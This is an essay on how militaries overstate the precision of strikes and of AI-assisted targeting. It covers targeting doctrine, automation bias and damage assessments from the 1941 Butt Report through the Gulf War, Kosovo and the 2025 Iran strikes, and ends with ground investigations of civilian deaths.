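# Overstated precision claims and human oversight of AI-assisted military targeting

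## What a precision claim measures and who checks it

In military usage, a precision strike directs a weapon at one chosen point, unlike the older practice of spreading bombs over an area. What counts as precise has changed with the technology. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Forces drew a circle of 1,000 feet (300 metres) around each target and called their raids precision bombing, though on most raids only about a fifth of the bombs landed inside it. A modern guided weapon can land within metres of its aim point, and suppliers and commanders now present artificial intelligence (AI) that helps choose targets as a way to make strikes more precise still.

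Later checks have often found less precision than armed forces first claimed. A claim is overstated if it gives a higher level of precision than an adequate check finds, whether or not anyone meant to mislead. Human oversight of AI targeting means people's power to understand, question, stop and later review what a system recommends or does. To use that power and check precision claims, they need facts. The most important is ground truth, meaning what was really at the target according to evidence that does not come from the system under review. Who collects that evidence, and when, depends on how a strike comes about.

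### From nomination to review

The US military follows *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting doctrine for all the armed forces, which divides the work into six phases. The commander sets objectives; staff develop and rank targets; planners compare the available weapons; the commander decides and assigns forces; a unit plans and carries out the mission; analysts assess the result. In practice, the phases overlap and loop back to earlier ones.

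An analyst who believes that a warehouse on the edge of a town holds rockets can nominate it as a target. Staff then open an electronic folder for intelligence, planning and legal material about it. When the folder meets a set standard, the warehouse goes onto a list of candidate targets. The commander may then ask the intelligence agencies to vet it, which means checking that it does what the folder describes. Vetting is optional, and the Joint Chiefs reserve it for targets that the commander thinks run a high risk of mischaracterisation or may serve both civilians and fighters, because vetting every target would overwhelm the agencies. The agencies' answer is not binding, so the commander may still attack if they are unsure.

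A board must then validate every candidate target by asking whether it fits the commander's guidance and whether striking it would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the standing orders on when troops may use force. This is a real check, but a board that works from the target folder will base its decision on any errors in it. Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places, but the list cannot help protect a new clinic until someone adds it.

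Once the warehouse has passed, analysts choose an aimpoint, a spot with measured coordinates in three dimensions. Planners pick a weapon and estimate the likely harm to people nearby, an aircrew releases the bomb, and the assessment begins. This deliberate process is for targets known in advance. For targets that turn up during the current operating period, usually 24 hours, staff use a compressed sequence known in doctrine as dynamic targeting: find, fix, track, target, engage. They have to answer the same questions in far less time.

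### Four things "precise" can mean

Weapon accuracy is the narrowest meaning: how close a weapon lands to the point it was aimed at. Engineers usually express it as circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the aim point within which half the weapons fall. The other half fall outside, a point that is easy to forget when a brochure gives the CEP as though it were a maximum. If misses scatter evenly around the aim point in the usual bell-shaped pattern, the share of weapons landing within a distance *r* is

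1 − 0.5^((r/CEP)²)

With a CEP of 10 metres, the formula predicts that about 94% of weapons land within 20 metres and 99.8% within 30. By the same formula, the wartime figure of a fifth of bombs within 1,000 feet implies a CEP of roughly 1,760 feet, a third of a mile. In practice, large misses are more common than the formula predicts, because the bell curve doesn't account for failures such as a broken fin or a jammed satellite signal. Still, this is the easiest meaning of "precise" to check, because a test team can drop weapons on a range and measure the distance from the target to each crater.

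Hitting the aim point is separate from identifying the target correctly, which means that the person or place aimed at is what the attacker believes it to be. Range tests cannot establish this for a particular warehouse. A guided bomb can land within a few metres of its aim point even when the attacker has misidentified the target. The legal scholars Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett observe in the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026) that a strike can count as technically precise simply because it hit its intended target, and that better guidance has done nothing to cure misidentification.

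People also use "precise" to mean that a strike harms few bystanders. A strike can fail this test even when everything above has gone right. For example, the rockets may be in the warehouse and the bomb may go through the roof, but the explosion kills a family next door. Planners try to predict such harm before a strike with casualty models and blast-radius calculations. Any count of the actual dead comes from a civilian harm assessment, an official review of whether a strike killed or injured civilians.

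The last meaning of precision concerns whether a strike has the effect the commander wanted. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define an effect as a change in the physical or behavioural state of a target, such as a radar that stops transmitting or a supply route that closes. A bomb may hit the correct hangar and hurt no civilians, yet achieve nothing because the aircraft left the day before.

A public statement that a strike was precise rarely specifies which of these the speaker means. The evidence available soon afterwards is often video of the weapon's impact, which supports claims about weapon accuracy but little else.

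### Why one figure misleads

Some invented numbers make the gap concrete. An air force reports that 95% of its weapons land where they should. Suppose that 90% of its target files are current, meaning that the building still has the use the file records, and that analysts interpret the intelligence in the file correctly 90% of the time. If the three kinds of error are independent of one another, the share of strikes that land on a target which really is what the attacker believed is

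0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.7695

or about 77%. Out of 1,000 strikes, 50 miss. Another 180 or so land exactly where the crew aimed them, on the wrong thing. Nearly four in five of the failures therefore involve a weapon that worked perfectly, and a reviewer who watched only the weapon video would score all 180 as successes.

In the same calculation, flawless weapons would raise the total from 77% to 81%, and halving the analysts' errors without changing the weapons would raise it by the same amount. An air force that has spent decades improving guidance may find that most of its remaining error comes from its files. Dorsey and Moffett suggest that outdated data may have been part of the cause of the strike on a girls' school at Minab in Iran.

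The errors are assumed to be independent, but they probably aren't. If they never fell on the same strike, the total would drop to 75%. If they overlapped as much as possible, it would rise to 90%. Some overlap is likely, because a district with few informants and little drone coverage tends to have both outdated files and poor analysis. Overlap raises the average but concentrates the errors in particular places. An air force could truthfully report a good overall figure while most of its strikes in one valley were hitting the wrong houses.

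The 95% figure is true, but it becomes an overstated claim, without anyone lying, when a listener or the next officer in the chain takes it as the answer to a question about identification.

### The review after the strike

Battle damage assessment (BDA) is the military's own review of what a strike hit and what effect it had. American analysts do it in three increasingly detailed phases.

Phase one of battle damage assessment covers physical damage, meaning whether the weapon hit and what it broke. The unit or service component that carried out the strike normally reports this, usually within hours and often from a single source such as cockpit video. Phase two covers function, since a radar may lose its cabin and still transmit from a spare, or look untouched and no longer work. Intelligence analysts at the joint force's headquarters normally make this judgement, with help from other agencies,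 by combining satellite images, intercepted signals and reports from the ground. Phase three covers how much capacity survives across the whole target system, such as an air defence network. The regional command's intelligence staff assess this with support from national agencies.

An obvious weakness of the arrangement is that the people who carried out the attack are the first to assess it. A less obvious one is that the method does not direct analysts to check whether the target was correctly identified. They are asked whether the weapon had the desired effect, how large the effect was, whether there was collateral damage to report, whether the strike met the commander's objectives, and whether to attack again. If the warehouse held flour, phase one will still record a destroyed warehouse. An analyst may well discover the error in phase two, when the expected secondary explosions fail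 to appear or the enemy's rocket fire continues. Overhead images also cannot show who was under a collapsed roof.

Analysts learn this method quickly. The Joint Targeting School's *Combat Assessment (CA) Course* (2026) teaches it in five training days in Virginia.

### Software that advises and weapons that act

A decision-support system is software that gathers data and suggests targets or actions while a person makes the decision. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) divide its functions into describing (filtering and flagging information), forecasting (where enemy troops may move) and recommending (which target, which weapon). One program may do any or all of these. The idea is old, but machine learning can now merge many streams of data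 that no team of analysts could read in time.

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention once someone has switched it on. Some classifications include even landmines. Autonomous weapons operate only during a mission, whereas decision-support software can contribute to almost every phase of targeting. It can list people whose daily movements resemble those of known suspects, alert an operator when a chosen person reaches a given place, recommend which bomb to use, and help assess the damage afterwards.

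An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack unless something prevents it, whereas a decision-support system that makes the same mistake causes harm only if a person acts on its suggestion. The safety of decision support therefore depends on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the software's output. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) reports a common assumption that errors in advisory software are not critical, because a human will catch them, and argues that this assumption has led people to underestimate how much the software shapes decisions.

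There are good reasons to side with Dorsey here. Software that ranks targets also determines which ones the user never looks at, so a careful officer can reject a bad suggestion and still have no chance to notice an omission. The boundary between advising and acting can also depend on a setting. In the Patriot air defence system's manual mode, an operator decides to fire, while in its automatic mode the machine does. And where software uses the same feeds to contribute to both the target list and the damage assessment, the assessment is no longer independent evidence, because an error in the data can affect both and appear to be confirmed.

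The best-known American case is Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to pick out objects in drone footage that analysts had no time to watch. Its images now feed Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines many kinds of military data on one screen. Dorsey and Moffett describe the project's steady expansion from relieving analysts to supporting the entire targeting cycle. Test scores for Maven's image recognition measure how often the software labels an object correctly, which is one part of correct identification and has no bearing on where a bomb lands.

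### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice more than its reliability warrants. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice even though better evidence is available. For example, the software marks a truck as a rocket carrier, and the analyst approves it without replaying the video that shows farm workers climbing in. In an error of omission, a person fails to notice or act because the machine gave no warning. For example, nobody checks whether a building has become a school because the software didn't flag the change.

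The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right to follow it. An officer who saw the software make a mistake last week may dismiss its warning today that there are children in the courtyard. More scepticism is therefore not enough. Users need to trust the system about as much as its accuracy warrants, so they have to know how often it is right.

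An analyst may have heard that the software identifies targets correctly 90% of the time, and may check its suggestions about as carefully as that figure would justify. If the true figure in that city and month is 70%, the analyst will rely on the software too much because of the overstated claim, not because of laziness or awe. A correct figure would help this analyst more than training in critical thinking. Blanchard and Bruun also warn that distorted judgement may come from design choices rather than user error. A screen that shows a score without the evidence behind it gives the user little to assess.

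### The duty to verify

The law of armed conflict requires the attacker to check targets. Under the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and not a civilian. Feasible means practicable in the circumstances at the time, so an attacker must do more to verify a building that has been on a target list for months than a gun that is firing now. An object qualifies as a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction would bring a definite military advantage.

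If doubt remains about a person, the attacker must presume the person is a civilian, and the same presumption covers places that normally serve civilians, such as homes and schools. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but since 2023 the Pentagon's law of war manual has also told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. The proportionality test applies only after verification, and it forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Dorsey and Moffett complain that states increasingly skip to proportionality, accepting some civilian deaths instead of doing the slower work of verification.

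The treaty gives no percentage at which doubt ends, so a score of 0.9 beside a house does not by itself establish that the house is a military objective. Whether the score removes any doubt depends on how many of the houses the software previously scored at 0.9 turned out to be military objectives, who found out, and whether they used evidence from outside the system. A commander who cannot get that record has very little verification. The public cannot get it either. Lucy Suchman points out in *AI Aids the Pretense of Military “Precision”*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that neither the Pentagon nor allied militaries publish the details needed to judge whether AI threat prediction and targeting are valid. The commander's legal responsibility for the attack is the same with or without the software.

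## Damage assessments after air campaigns

The oldest way to check a precision claim is to inspect the target. Analysts can photograph it after a raid and examine it on the ground once the fighting stops. In five air campaigns between 1941 and 2025, people outside the bombing units checked claims this way, and each time they found less than commanders or suppliers had first claimed. The claims and the checks did not always measure the same thing, so some of the gaps are smaller than they look. Exposing an overstatement did not always lead to more careful bombing.

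### The Butt Report

Early in the Second World War, RAF Bomber Command attacked Germany mostly at night and relied almost entirely on its crews' reports to judge what it had hit. The Air Staff, who planned the RAF's campaigns, largely accepted these reports. In their January 1941 plan to bomb German oil plants, they assumed that half of the aircraft sent would find the target and that the aiming error on moonlit nights would not exceed 300 yards (270 metres). Sir Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, assured Winston Churchill that the plan was based on real experience of night raids.

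On Christmas Eve 1940 the RAF photographed two oil plants at Gelsenkirchen, in the Ruhr industrial region, which nearly 300 bombers had supposedly attacked with about 260 tons of high explosive. Neither plant had suffered major damage. A report on the photographs went to Charles Portal, the Chief of the Air Staff, the day before he submitted his paper on the plan to bomb German oil plants, but the Air Staff took weeks to recognize it as evidence against the plan.

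Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, assigned a systematic check of the crews' reports to David Bensusan-Butt, a young economist on his staff. By then the RAF was fitting bombers with cameras that took a flash photograph of the ground at about the time of the attack. Interpreters worked out where each picture had been taken, and Butt compared 633 of them, from about a hundred raids in June and July 1941, with what the crews had reported.

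Butt found that of the aircraft recorded as attacking their target, one in three had come within five miles (8 km) of it. The figure was two in three over the French ports, one in four over Germany, and one in ten over the Ruhr. It was two in five under a full moon and one in fifteen with no moon. These fractions overstate the force's accuracy because they exclude the aircraft that set out but never claimed to have attacked, about a third of the total. Counting those, roughly one in five got within five miles. A circle of that radius covers nearly 80 square miles, so a crew counted as within five miles could still have dropped its bombs in a field.

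Senior officers disputed the Butt Report's statistics. Sir Richard Peirse, who led Bomber Command, thought such poor accuracy could not have produced the known damage. Others pointed out that the weather had been bad and that the photographs covered only a tenth of the sorties. Butt acknowledged that nearly half of the photographs were not taken at the moment of bombing. One staff officer suspected that squadron commanders gave the cameras to the crews they trusted least, while Arthur Harris, who later took over the command, believed the best crews got them.

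These complaints were fair, and repeating the study was the way to settle them. Bomber Command's own new research section reviewed the following three months and found that only 15% of aircraft had bombed within five miles of the target, according to *Bomber Command in Crisis, 1941–42 Part I* (2015).

Portal accepted that night bombing was perhaps the greatest operational problem the RAF had, and the service put more effort into navigation, including radio and radar aids that later improved accuracy a good deal. But the Air Staff also drew another conclusion. If crews could not find a factory, they could aim at a town. In September 1941 the planners proposed to destroy 43 German towns with a combined population of 15 million, and their arithmetic went like this:

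- 15,000,000 people ÷ 800 people per ton = 18,750 tons of bombs a month on the towns
- 18,750 ÷ 0.25 = 75,000 tons a month leaving Britain
- 75,000 ÷ 3 tons per aircraft = 25,000 sorties a month
- 25,000 ÷ 100 sorties per squadron = 250 squadrons of 16 aircraft, or 4,000 bombers

The 0.25 is the share of aircraft that the planners expected to attack the right place, which is close to Butt's figure for Germany. They treated poor accuracy as fixed and asked for four times as many bombers to compensate. But Churchill told Portal that if only a quarter of the bombs hit, perfect accuracy would be worth as much as quadrupling the force. He also doubted that bombing alone would decide the war.

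The Butt Report was only one cause of area bombing. The Chiefs of Staff had already called civilian morale Germany's most vulnerable point in June 1941, and *Bomber Command in Crisis, 1941–42 Part I* warns against exaggerating the report's significance. But the report removed the main alternative, since nobody could defend a plan to hit railway yards with crews who could not reliably find the right city. In February 1942 a directive made area attack official policy. Correcting the claim made things worse for people living in Germany, because the government still wanted to bomb the country and had changed only its view of what its crews could hit.

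### The Norden bombsight

American commanders hoped to avoid the problem by bombing in daylight with a better instrument, the Norden bombsight. This mechanical computer, which the engineer Carl Norden had developed for the US Navy, used the aircraft's height, speed and drift to work out when to release the bombs. Its promoters claimed that it could put a bomb in a pickle barrel from 20,000 feet. Bombardiers practised with it over American ranges, in clear air and without enemy fire.

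Over Germany, bomber crews flew through cloud and anti-aircraft fire in large formations, and most released their bombs when the lead aircraft did. Even with a flawless bombsight, the bombs would have scattered across the width of the formation.

The War Department set up the United States Strategic Bombing Survey in November 1944 to find out what the bombing had achieved. Its teams, about a thousand civilians and soldiers under an insurance executive, Franklin D'Olier, followed the armies into Germany, inspected factories, collected records and questioned officials. Their work is the source of the wartime figure that about 20% of bombs fell within 1,000 feet of the aim point. A circle with that radius covers 72 acres (29 hectares).

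The 20% is an average over the war, and accuracy improved. In the best month, February 1945, the figure reached 70%. The bell-curve formula gives a CEP of about 760 feet for that month.

The survey published its summary in September 1945, too late to affect any raid on Germany. The summary did little damage to bombing's reputation because the survey also judged Allied air power to have been decisive in western Europe. Its teams found no evidence that the raids on Germany's ball-bearing factories, in which the Allies lost many bombers, had measurably affected essential war production, although photographs had shown heavy damage to the buildings.

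### Scoring hits in the Gulf War

By 1991 an aircraft could steer a bomb onto a spot of laser light, and claims about bombing accuracy had grown too. A former Secretary of the Air Force said that a target the size of an aircraft shelter could have taken 9,000 bombs in the Second World War and 300 in Vietnam, and now took one from an F-117. The F-117 was a stealth aircraft, designed to be hard to detect by radar, and flew only at night over Iraq. In April 1992 the Pentagon told Congress that 1,634 of the 2,040 bombs F-117s dropped in the war, or 80%, had hit. Lockheed, the manufacturer, called this unprecedented.

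Two members of Congress asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, to examine the claims made for the whole air campaign. GAO staff interviewed more than 100 pilots and compared strike records with damage assessments by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). For the F-117, they used the F-117 wing's own database, whose analysts had watched the cockpit video after each night's raids.

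GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), the public version of the study, reports that 535 of the 1,677 hits in the database, about a third, had no supporting video or conflicted with other entries. In 96 cases there was no video and the wing had taken the pilot's word. In 69 the tape was poor or didn't show the impact. Remarks on 49 hits contradicted the score, for example by saying that the weapon was a dud or had struck the wrong bunker. The largest group, 360, had a recorded miss distance from the aim point, in one case 164.5 metres. Some hits fell into more than one group.

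The wing loosened its rules for scoring bombs during the war. In peacetime training, its officers treated a bomb that landed more than three feet from the aim point as a gross error, and a drop without video as a miss. In combat, they counted a hit whenever they judged that the bomb had probably hurt the enemy, even if it had struck a bunker next to the target. Yet after the war, in a September 1991 white paper, the Air Force told the public that a bomb that hit the right building in the wrong spot had counted as a miss.

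Other crews faced stricter scoring than F-117 pilots did. Analysts credited A-10 pilots with one tank for every three they claimed. The wing justified taking F-117 pilots at their word by saying the aircraft had shown superior accuracy in the war. That reasoning is circular, because the evidence for the accuracy was the hit rate those pilots reported.

If none of the doubtful hits counted, the rate would fall to about 55%, so GAO put the true figure somewhere between 55% and 80%. At the head of its letter to Congress, however, it gave a lower range. A quarter of planned F-117 strikes had ended without a bomb being dropped, usually because of the weather. Allowing for this, the chance that a planned strike would hit its target was between

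0.75 × 0.55 ≈ 0.41 and 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60

Planners need the 41% to 60% figure, but it cannot fairly be compared with the Pentagon's 80%, which was a share of the bombs dropped. GAO's letter made that comparison and called 41% to 60% the "bomb hit rate". The Pentagon, commenting on an earlier draft, had misread the range to its own disadvantage and written that two out of every five bombs delivered were on target. As a share of bombs dropped, GAO's finding was 55% to 80%, against the Pentagon's 80%.

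The bottom of that range is probably also too low. Half of the 360 recorded misses were under five metres, and a large bomb landing that close would wreck most targets. Counting those alone as hits would raise the lower bound to nearly 65%, unless other entries cast doubt on them. GAO exposed a problem with the scoring more than with the weapon, because nobody outside the wing could have worked out from the published figure how hits were counted.

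Some claims gave a number for something easy and left the listener to assume something harder. The Pentagon's report gave the Tomahawk cruise missile a "launching system success rate" of 98%. Of 288 missiles launched, 282 had made the change from booster rocket to cruising flight, which is 98%, and has nothing to do with where they came down. The Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated in April 1991 that 85% had hit their intended targets. A later study by the Center for Naval Analyses and the DIA found that the missile had done less well than that, but censors removed its figures from the public version. (The Army's claims for its Patriot interceptors, from the same war, also shrank under examination.)

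Texas Instruments advertised its laser guidance kit with the slogan "one target, one bomb", which Pentagon officials adopted. GAO examined 20 targets with one aim point each and found that none had received just one bomb. The average was four and the maximum ten. The Pentagon reasonably objected that bunkers and bridges often need several bombs even when every one hits. The count is therefore weak evidence of how well the guidance worked. But some of the extra bombs were wasted. At Tallil airfield, aircraft hit one bunker with at least seven bombs, although video showed that the third and fourth had already done the intended damage. The planners had either not received the damage assessment or not understood it.

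Lockheed said that on the first night F-117s struck 37 high-value targets and brought down Iraq's air defence system, but the wing's own database showed hits on 21 of the 37. The DIA then assessed 11 air defence targets and recommended attacking eight of them again.

The Pentagon and its supporters disputed the analysis. Frederick Frostic, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, called it simplistic because the advanced weapons had faced the toughest defences, The Spokesman-Review reported. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* attacked the summary published in 1996 for giving the impression that stealth aircraft and guided weapons were no better than older, cheaper ones. The Pentagon conceded that it had given Congress "exaggerated information" about the hit rate but insisted that the results were still a "quantum leap in bombing accuracy". It was right on both points, but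 the full public correction came five years after the claim. By then, the Pentagon's 1993 review of its forces had already cited the performance of stealth and laser-guided bombs in Iraq as a reason for its proposed purchases.

### Counting tanks in Kosovo

In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to drive Serb forces out of Kosovo. Afterwards General Henry Shelton, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced that NATO aircraft had destroyed "around 120 tanks", about 220 armoured personnel carriers and up to 450 guns and mortars, as quoted in Democracy Now!'s *Serbian Historian Responds to Pentagon Report On NATO Bombing*. The Serb ground commander said he had lost 13 tanks. NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, dismissed this as disinformation, but his staff told him privately that it might be true. He sent about 30 experts, most of them from the US Air Force, to investigate.

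After NATO's air campaign, an assessment team spent weeks searching Kosovo on foot and by helicopter. *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed* (Dejevsky, 2000) reported that the team logged 58 successful strikes, against 744 that NATO had listed as confirmed. The team found the wrecks of 14 tanks, 18 personnel carriers and 20 artillery pieces, according to The Irish Times' *Report claims NATO lost war in Kosovo*. These numbers became public only in May 2000, when Newsweek obtained a draft of the team's work and accused the Air Force of suppressing it.

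NATO had by then published its own count. In September 1999 General John Corley, who led the assessment, reported 93 successful strikes on tanks, based on wrecks, cockpit video, overhead images and other evidence. Pilots had claimed 181. Of the other 88 claims, NATO could not confirm 60, judged nine to be hits on decoys and treated 19 as repeat hits. Several other estimates circulated inside the military.

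| Who counted | What they counted | Tanks |
|---|---|---|
| Serb ground commander | Losses he admitted | 13 |
| Search team | Wrecks on the ground | 14 |
| NATO, September 1999 | Strikes supported by several kinds of evidence | 93 |
| US joint analysis centre | Pilots' claims it accepted | 110 |
| General Shelton, June 1999 | Tanks killed | about 120 |
| US Air Forces in Europe | Pilots' claims it found plausible | 124 |
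| NATO pilots | Their own reported hits | 181 |

The main defence of the higher figures was that the Serbs had taken the wrecks away. Corley told reporters that armies clean up battlefields as a matter of doctrine, and that they strip damaged vehicles for parts or repair them. The Independent noted that NATO had described the same forces as pinned down during the campaign, yet they had apparently hauled off dozens of tanks, 79 if both counts are right. NATO answered that the Serbs moved under cloud cover, and that pilots held back from attacking some damaged vehicles for fear of harming civilians.

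A critical letter in Air & Space Forces Magazine cited Air Force documents as showing that Corley's team could make a case for only 77 tanks, and reached 93 by reclassifying 16 strikes from repeat hits to separate kills. The magazine itself defended the Air Force at length. *True Blue* (2000) denied any cover-up, and *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* explained that Newsweek had a working draft of one volume of a larger study. Corley said he knew of no suppressed study.

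The search team's 14 and NATO's 93 need not contradict each other. A tank that lost a track and was back in service two weeks later belongs in NATO's count but leaves no wreck. The search team's figure is best treated as a minimum for tanks destroyed, and NATO's as an upper estimate of tanks hit that involves a good deal of judgement. The evidence is not enough to determine how many of the other 79 tanks were permanently out of action. Neither figure supports Shelton's 120, which NATO's own review cut by more than a fifth within about three months, quickly by the standards of earlier wars.

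### The dispute over Iran's nuclear sites

In June 2025 American aircraft and missiles struck three Iranian nuclear sites, at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, and President Donald Trump announced that the strikes had obliterated them. Within days, journalists obtained a Defense Intelligence Agency assessment that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear programme back by only months. The agency described the assessment as preliminary and low in confidence.

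Zachary Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reported for CNN in 2026 that the assessment came from a phase three review, the deepest stage of battle damage assessment. The regional command had not asked for the review, but DIA analysts went ahead because they normally did this work. The leak angered the White House and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. An analyst at the agency could reasonably suspect that the leak led to his removal, but the order of events does not prove it, and Cohen's sources were anonymous.

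Other official estimates soon followed. CIA Director John Ratcliffe said that several key facilities would take years to rebuild. In early July, a Pentagon spokesman estimated that Iran's nuclear program had been set back one to two years. Rafael Grossi, head of the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency, thought that Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. All three agreed that the damage was severe, but none of their estimates amounted to obliteration. When they spoke, no inspector had been inside the underground halls at Fordow, and the agency could not account for Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium.

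The dispute over the U.S. strikes on Fordow was mainly about how effective they were, which depends on what happened to machinery far below ground and on what the Iranians had moved beforehand. There was little argument about the weapons' accuracy. The Pentagon said its heaviest bombs had gone down the ventilation shafts as intended, and satellite images showed holes where it said the bombs had entered.

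The Air Force had a similar problem at the Baghdad nuclear research centre in 1991. A general told Congress that F-117s had destroyed three of the centre's four reactors in one night, after a failed raid by conventional aircraft. GAO found that the DIA had not considered the centre destroyed. F-117s returned on seven more nights and dropped another 66 bombs. In the last week of the war, a secret DIA assessment still recommended hitting four aim points again if the goal was to end all work at the site.

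Commanders had not ordered a phase three review of the Minab school strike by early July 2026. One of Cohen's sources attributed this to a wish to avoid a repeat of the row over Iran, but a US official said a separate investigation was meant to replace the review.

### What the damage record leaves out

Weapons became far more accurate over these eighty years, and most of the overstated claims exaggerated this real improvement. Butt counted bombers that came within five miles of their targets, and the Strategic Bombing Survey counted bombs that fell within 1,000 feet. Half of the F-117 "hits" with a recorded error landed within five metres. The team in Kosovo could not find many of the tanks reported destroyed, but it found that the bombing of fixed targets was highly accurate.

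Photographs, video and wrecks are good evidence of physical hits, but analysts often lack them. In 1991 the DIA assessed 357 of the 862 strategic targets for which strike records existed, in most cases without anyone visiting the site. Even a complete set of assessments would have covered only targets on the attacker's own list. According to wartime assessments, the coalition destroyed 16 of 21 known nuclear, biological and chemical sites. But planners had identified less than 15% of Iraq's nuclear-related facilities, and images of bomb damage could not have revealed the ones they missed.

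A target list can also contain the wrong building. In May 1999 American bombs struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which intelligence officers had mistaken for a Yugoslav arms agency. Judged by distance from the aim point, the strike was a success. GAO found that flying higher kept pilots away from Iraqi guns but made it harder for them to see what they were attacking, so it could make misidentification more likely without changing the hit rate.

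The damage counts in Kosovo, which ranged from the Serb general's 13 tanks to the pilots' 181, did not include people. *Civilian Deaths in the NATO Air Campaign* records that the campaign used a higher share of precision-guided weapons than any earlier major conflict but still killed civilians. Investigators had to get the number and names of the dead from hospitals, graveyards and families because the cockpit video did not show them.

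## Ground investigations of civilian deaths

Since about 2014, the US military has used a standard procedure to review reports of civilian deaths, but its reviewers seldom visit strike sites or talk to witnesses. Journalists and human rights groups who visited strike sites in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan have consistently found more civilian deaths than the official reviews did, though how many more depends a good deal on what they compared.

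### How the military judges an allegation

Reports of civilian deaths may come from within the armed forces, when a pilot or video analyst thinks there was a civilian in the rubble or analysts notice unexpected damage around the target. American commanders have been required to order a check for such damage only since 2019. Reports also come from residents, journalists, charities and social media.

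*U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022) describes how the U.S. military assesses reports that its strikes harmed civilians. Congress required the study, and RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon, led it. A small team at headquarters compares the reported date and place with the military's strike logs. If no strike matches, the team can close the case. If one does, the team asks the responsible unit for its records and reviews video, chat messages and any damage assessment. It marks the report credible if it decides that the strike "more likely than not" killed or injured civilians. It marks every other report non-credible, whether the evidence shows that nobody died or there is too little evidence to tell. A commander may order a fuller investigation into how the deaths happened, but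 doesn't have to.

McNerney and colleagues found that the real standard was higher than the stated one of "more likely than not", which suggests just above even odds. Part of the reason may be that the team cannot assess a report unless it finds the strike in the logs, which have gaps. Staff typed some entries by hand, and some reviewers had no access to the classified network that held the damage assessments. After a change of video storage system, one official had to fly to another country to get a copy of the old database. McNerney told Army Times (*Pentagon's civilian casualty tracking a hot mess*, 2022) that staff kept spreadsheets on various shared drives and compiled the information only when somebody asked.

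In 19 of 21 cases in Afghanistan in 2010, ground investigators found civilian casualties that the military's video review had missed. These cases show that a video with no visible civilian casualties is weak evidence that there were none. They don't give the error rate for all strikes, since investigators presumably went where they had reason to suspect civilian casualties.

Which deaths the cameras miss matters as well. In 2018 the Joint Staff, which supports the Joint Chiefs, reviewed 191 incidents in the war against the Islamic State (ISIS) that the military had accepted as credible. Military sources had identified 168 of them and outsiders only 23. Yet outside reports accounted for 58% of the civilian casualties that the military identified from 2015 to 2017. If both figures describe the same incidents, the average incident that outsiders reported was about ten times as bad as the average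 one that the military found for itself:

(58 ÷ 23) ÷ (42 ÷ 168) ≈ 10

McNerney and colleagues explain that military sources are good at spotting people in the open or in vehicles but poor at spotting them inside buildings, where a single bomb kills many more.

### The Razzo houses

On 20 September 2015 the American-led coalition fighting ISIS bombed two neighbouring houses in Mosul, Iraq. The same day it posted a video of the strike online, with a caption saying it had destroyed a car-bomb factory. The houses belonged to Basim Razzo, an account manager for a telecommunications company, and his brother. The bombs killed Razzo's wife, daughter, brother and nephew. Khan and Gopal (2017) reconstructed the strike in *The Uncounted*, a New York Times Magazine investigation.

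The coalition had intelligence that the houses were an ISIS command centre. The source had apparently confused them with a neighbouring compound that ISIS had briefly occupied. A drone filmed the property for 95 minutes, in short spells over three days. Analysts saw no weapons, but noted that ISIS fighters tend to hide theirs. They saw men open a gate for a visitor, which they judged consistent with a headquarters. They saw no women or children outdoors, but most of the filming took place in intense afternoon heat, in a city where women rarely left home for fear of the religious police. With the footage filmed and interpreted this way, ordinary behaviour was unlikely to convince analysts that the family were civilians.

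The strike was a complete success by the standards of a first damage assessment. It hit both aim points directly, and the coalition counted the dead as ISIS.

The civilian harm assessment did catch the error. After a relative of the family wrote an article for The New York Times, the military's reviewers found the allegation credible in October 2015 and recommended a full investigation. The military did not act on the recommendation at the time. It also left the four deaths out of the public count, which a spokesman later blamed on "an administrative oversight". Razzo took a nine-page dossier to the American embassy in Baghdad and got no answer. When Khan and Gopal asked about the strike in November 2016, a press officer replied that the log for that date was empty. The coalition admitted the strike that December, 15 months after it happened. Its investigation found no carelessness and judged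 the targeting process sound, although the drone footage no longer existed. Razzo refused an offer of $15,000.

Khan and Gopal told Airwars, a London-based group that tracks reports of civilian deaths, that they had chosen this as a best case (*Counting the Uncounted*, 2017). The coalition had planned the strike in advance and had to meet one of its highest standards of evidence, because the target was a supposed headquarters. The survivor spoke fluent English, and the coalition had published the video itself. Airwars had been collecting allegations for years, but few offered investigators these advantages.

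### Khan and Gopal's 103 sites

To find out how common such deaths were, Khan and Gopal needed to look at both strikes that had gone well and strikes that had gone badly. They chose three areas that ISIS had held in Nineveh province: the centre of the small town of Shura, the centre of the larger town of Qaiyara, and Aden, a crowded district of eastern Mosul. They visited every site in these areas that an airstrike had hit under ISIS rule, 103 in all. They went house to house and used satellite images to make sure they hadn't missed any. They left out buildings that Iraqi troops had damaged in ground fighting or that residents had blown up in revenge. They interviewed witnesses at each site and searched the rubble for bomb fragments and signs of ISIS. They also checked every reported death with local officials, security forces or health workers.

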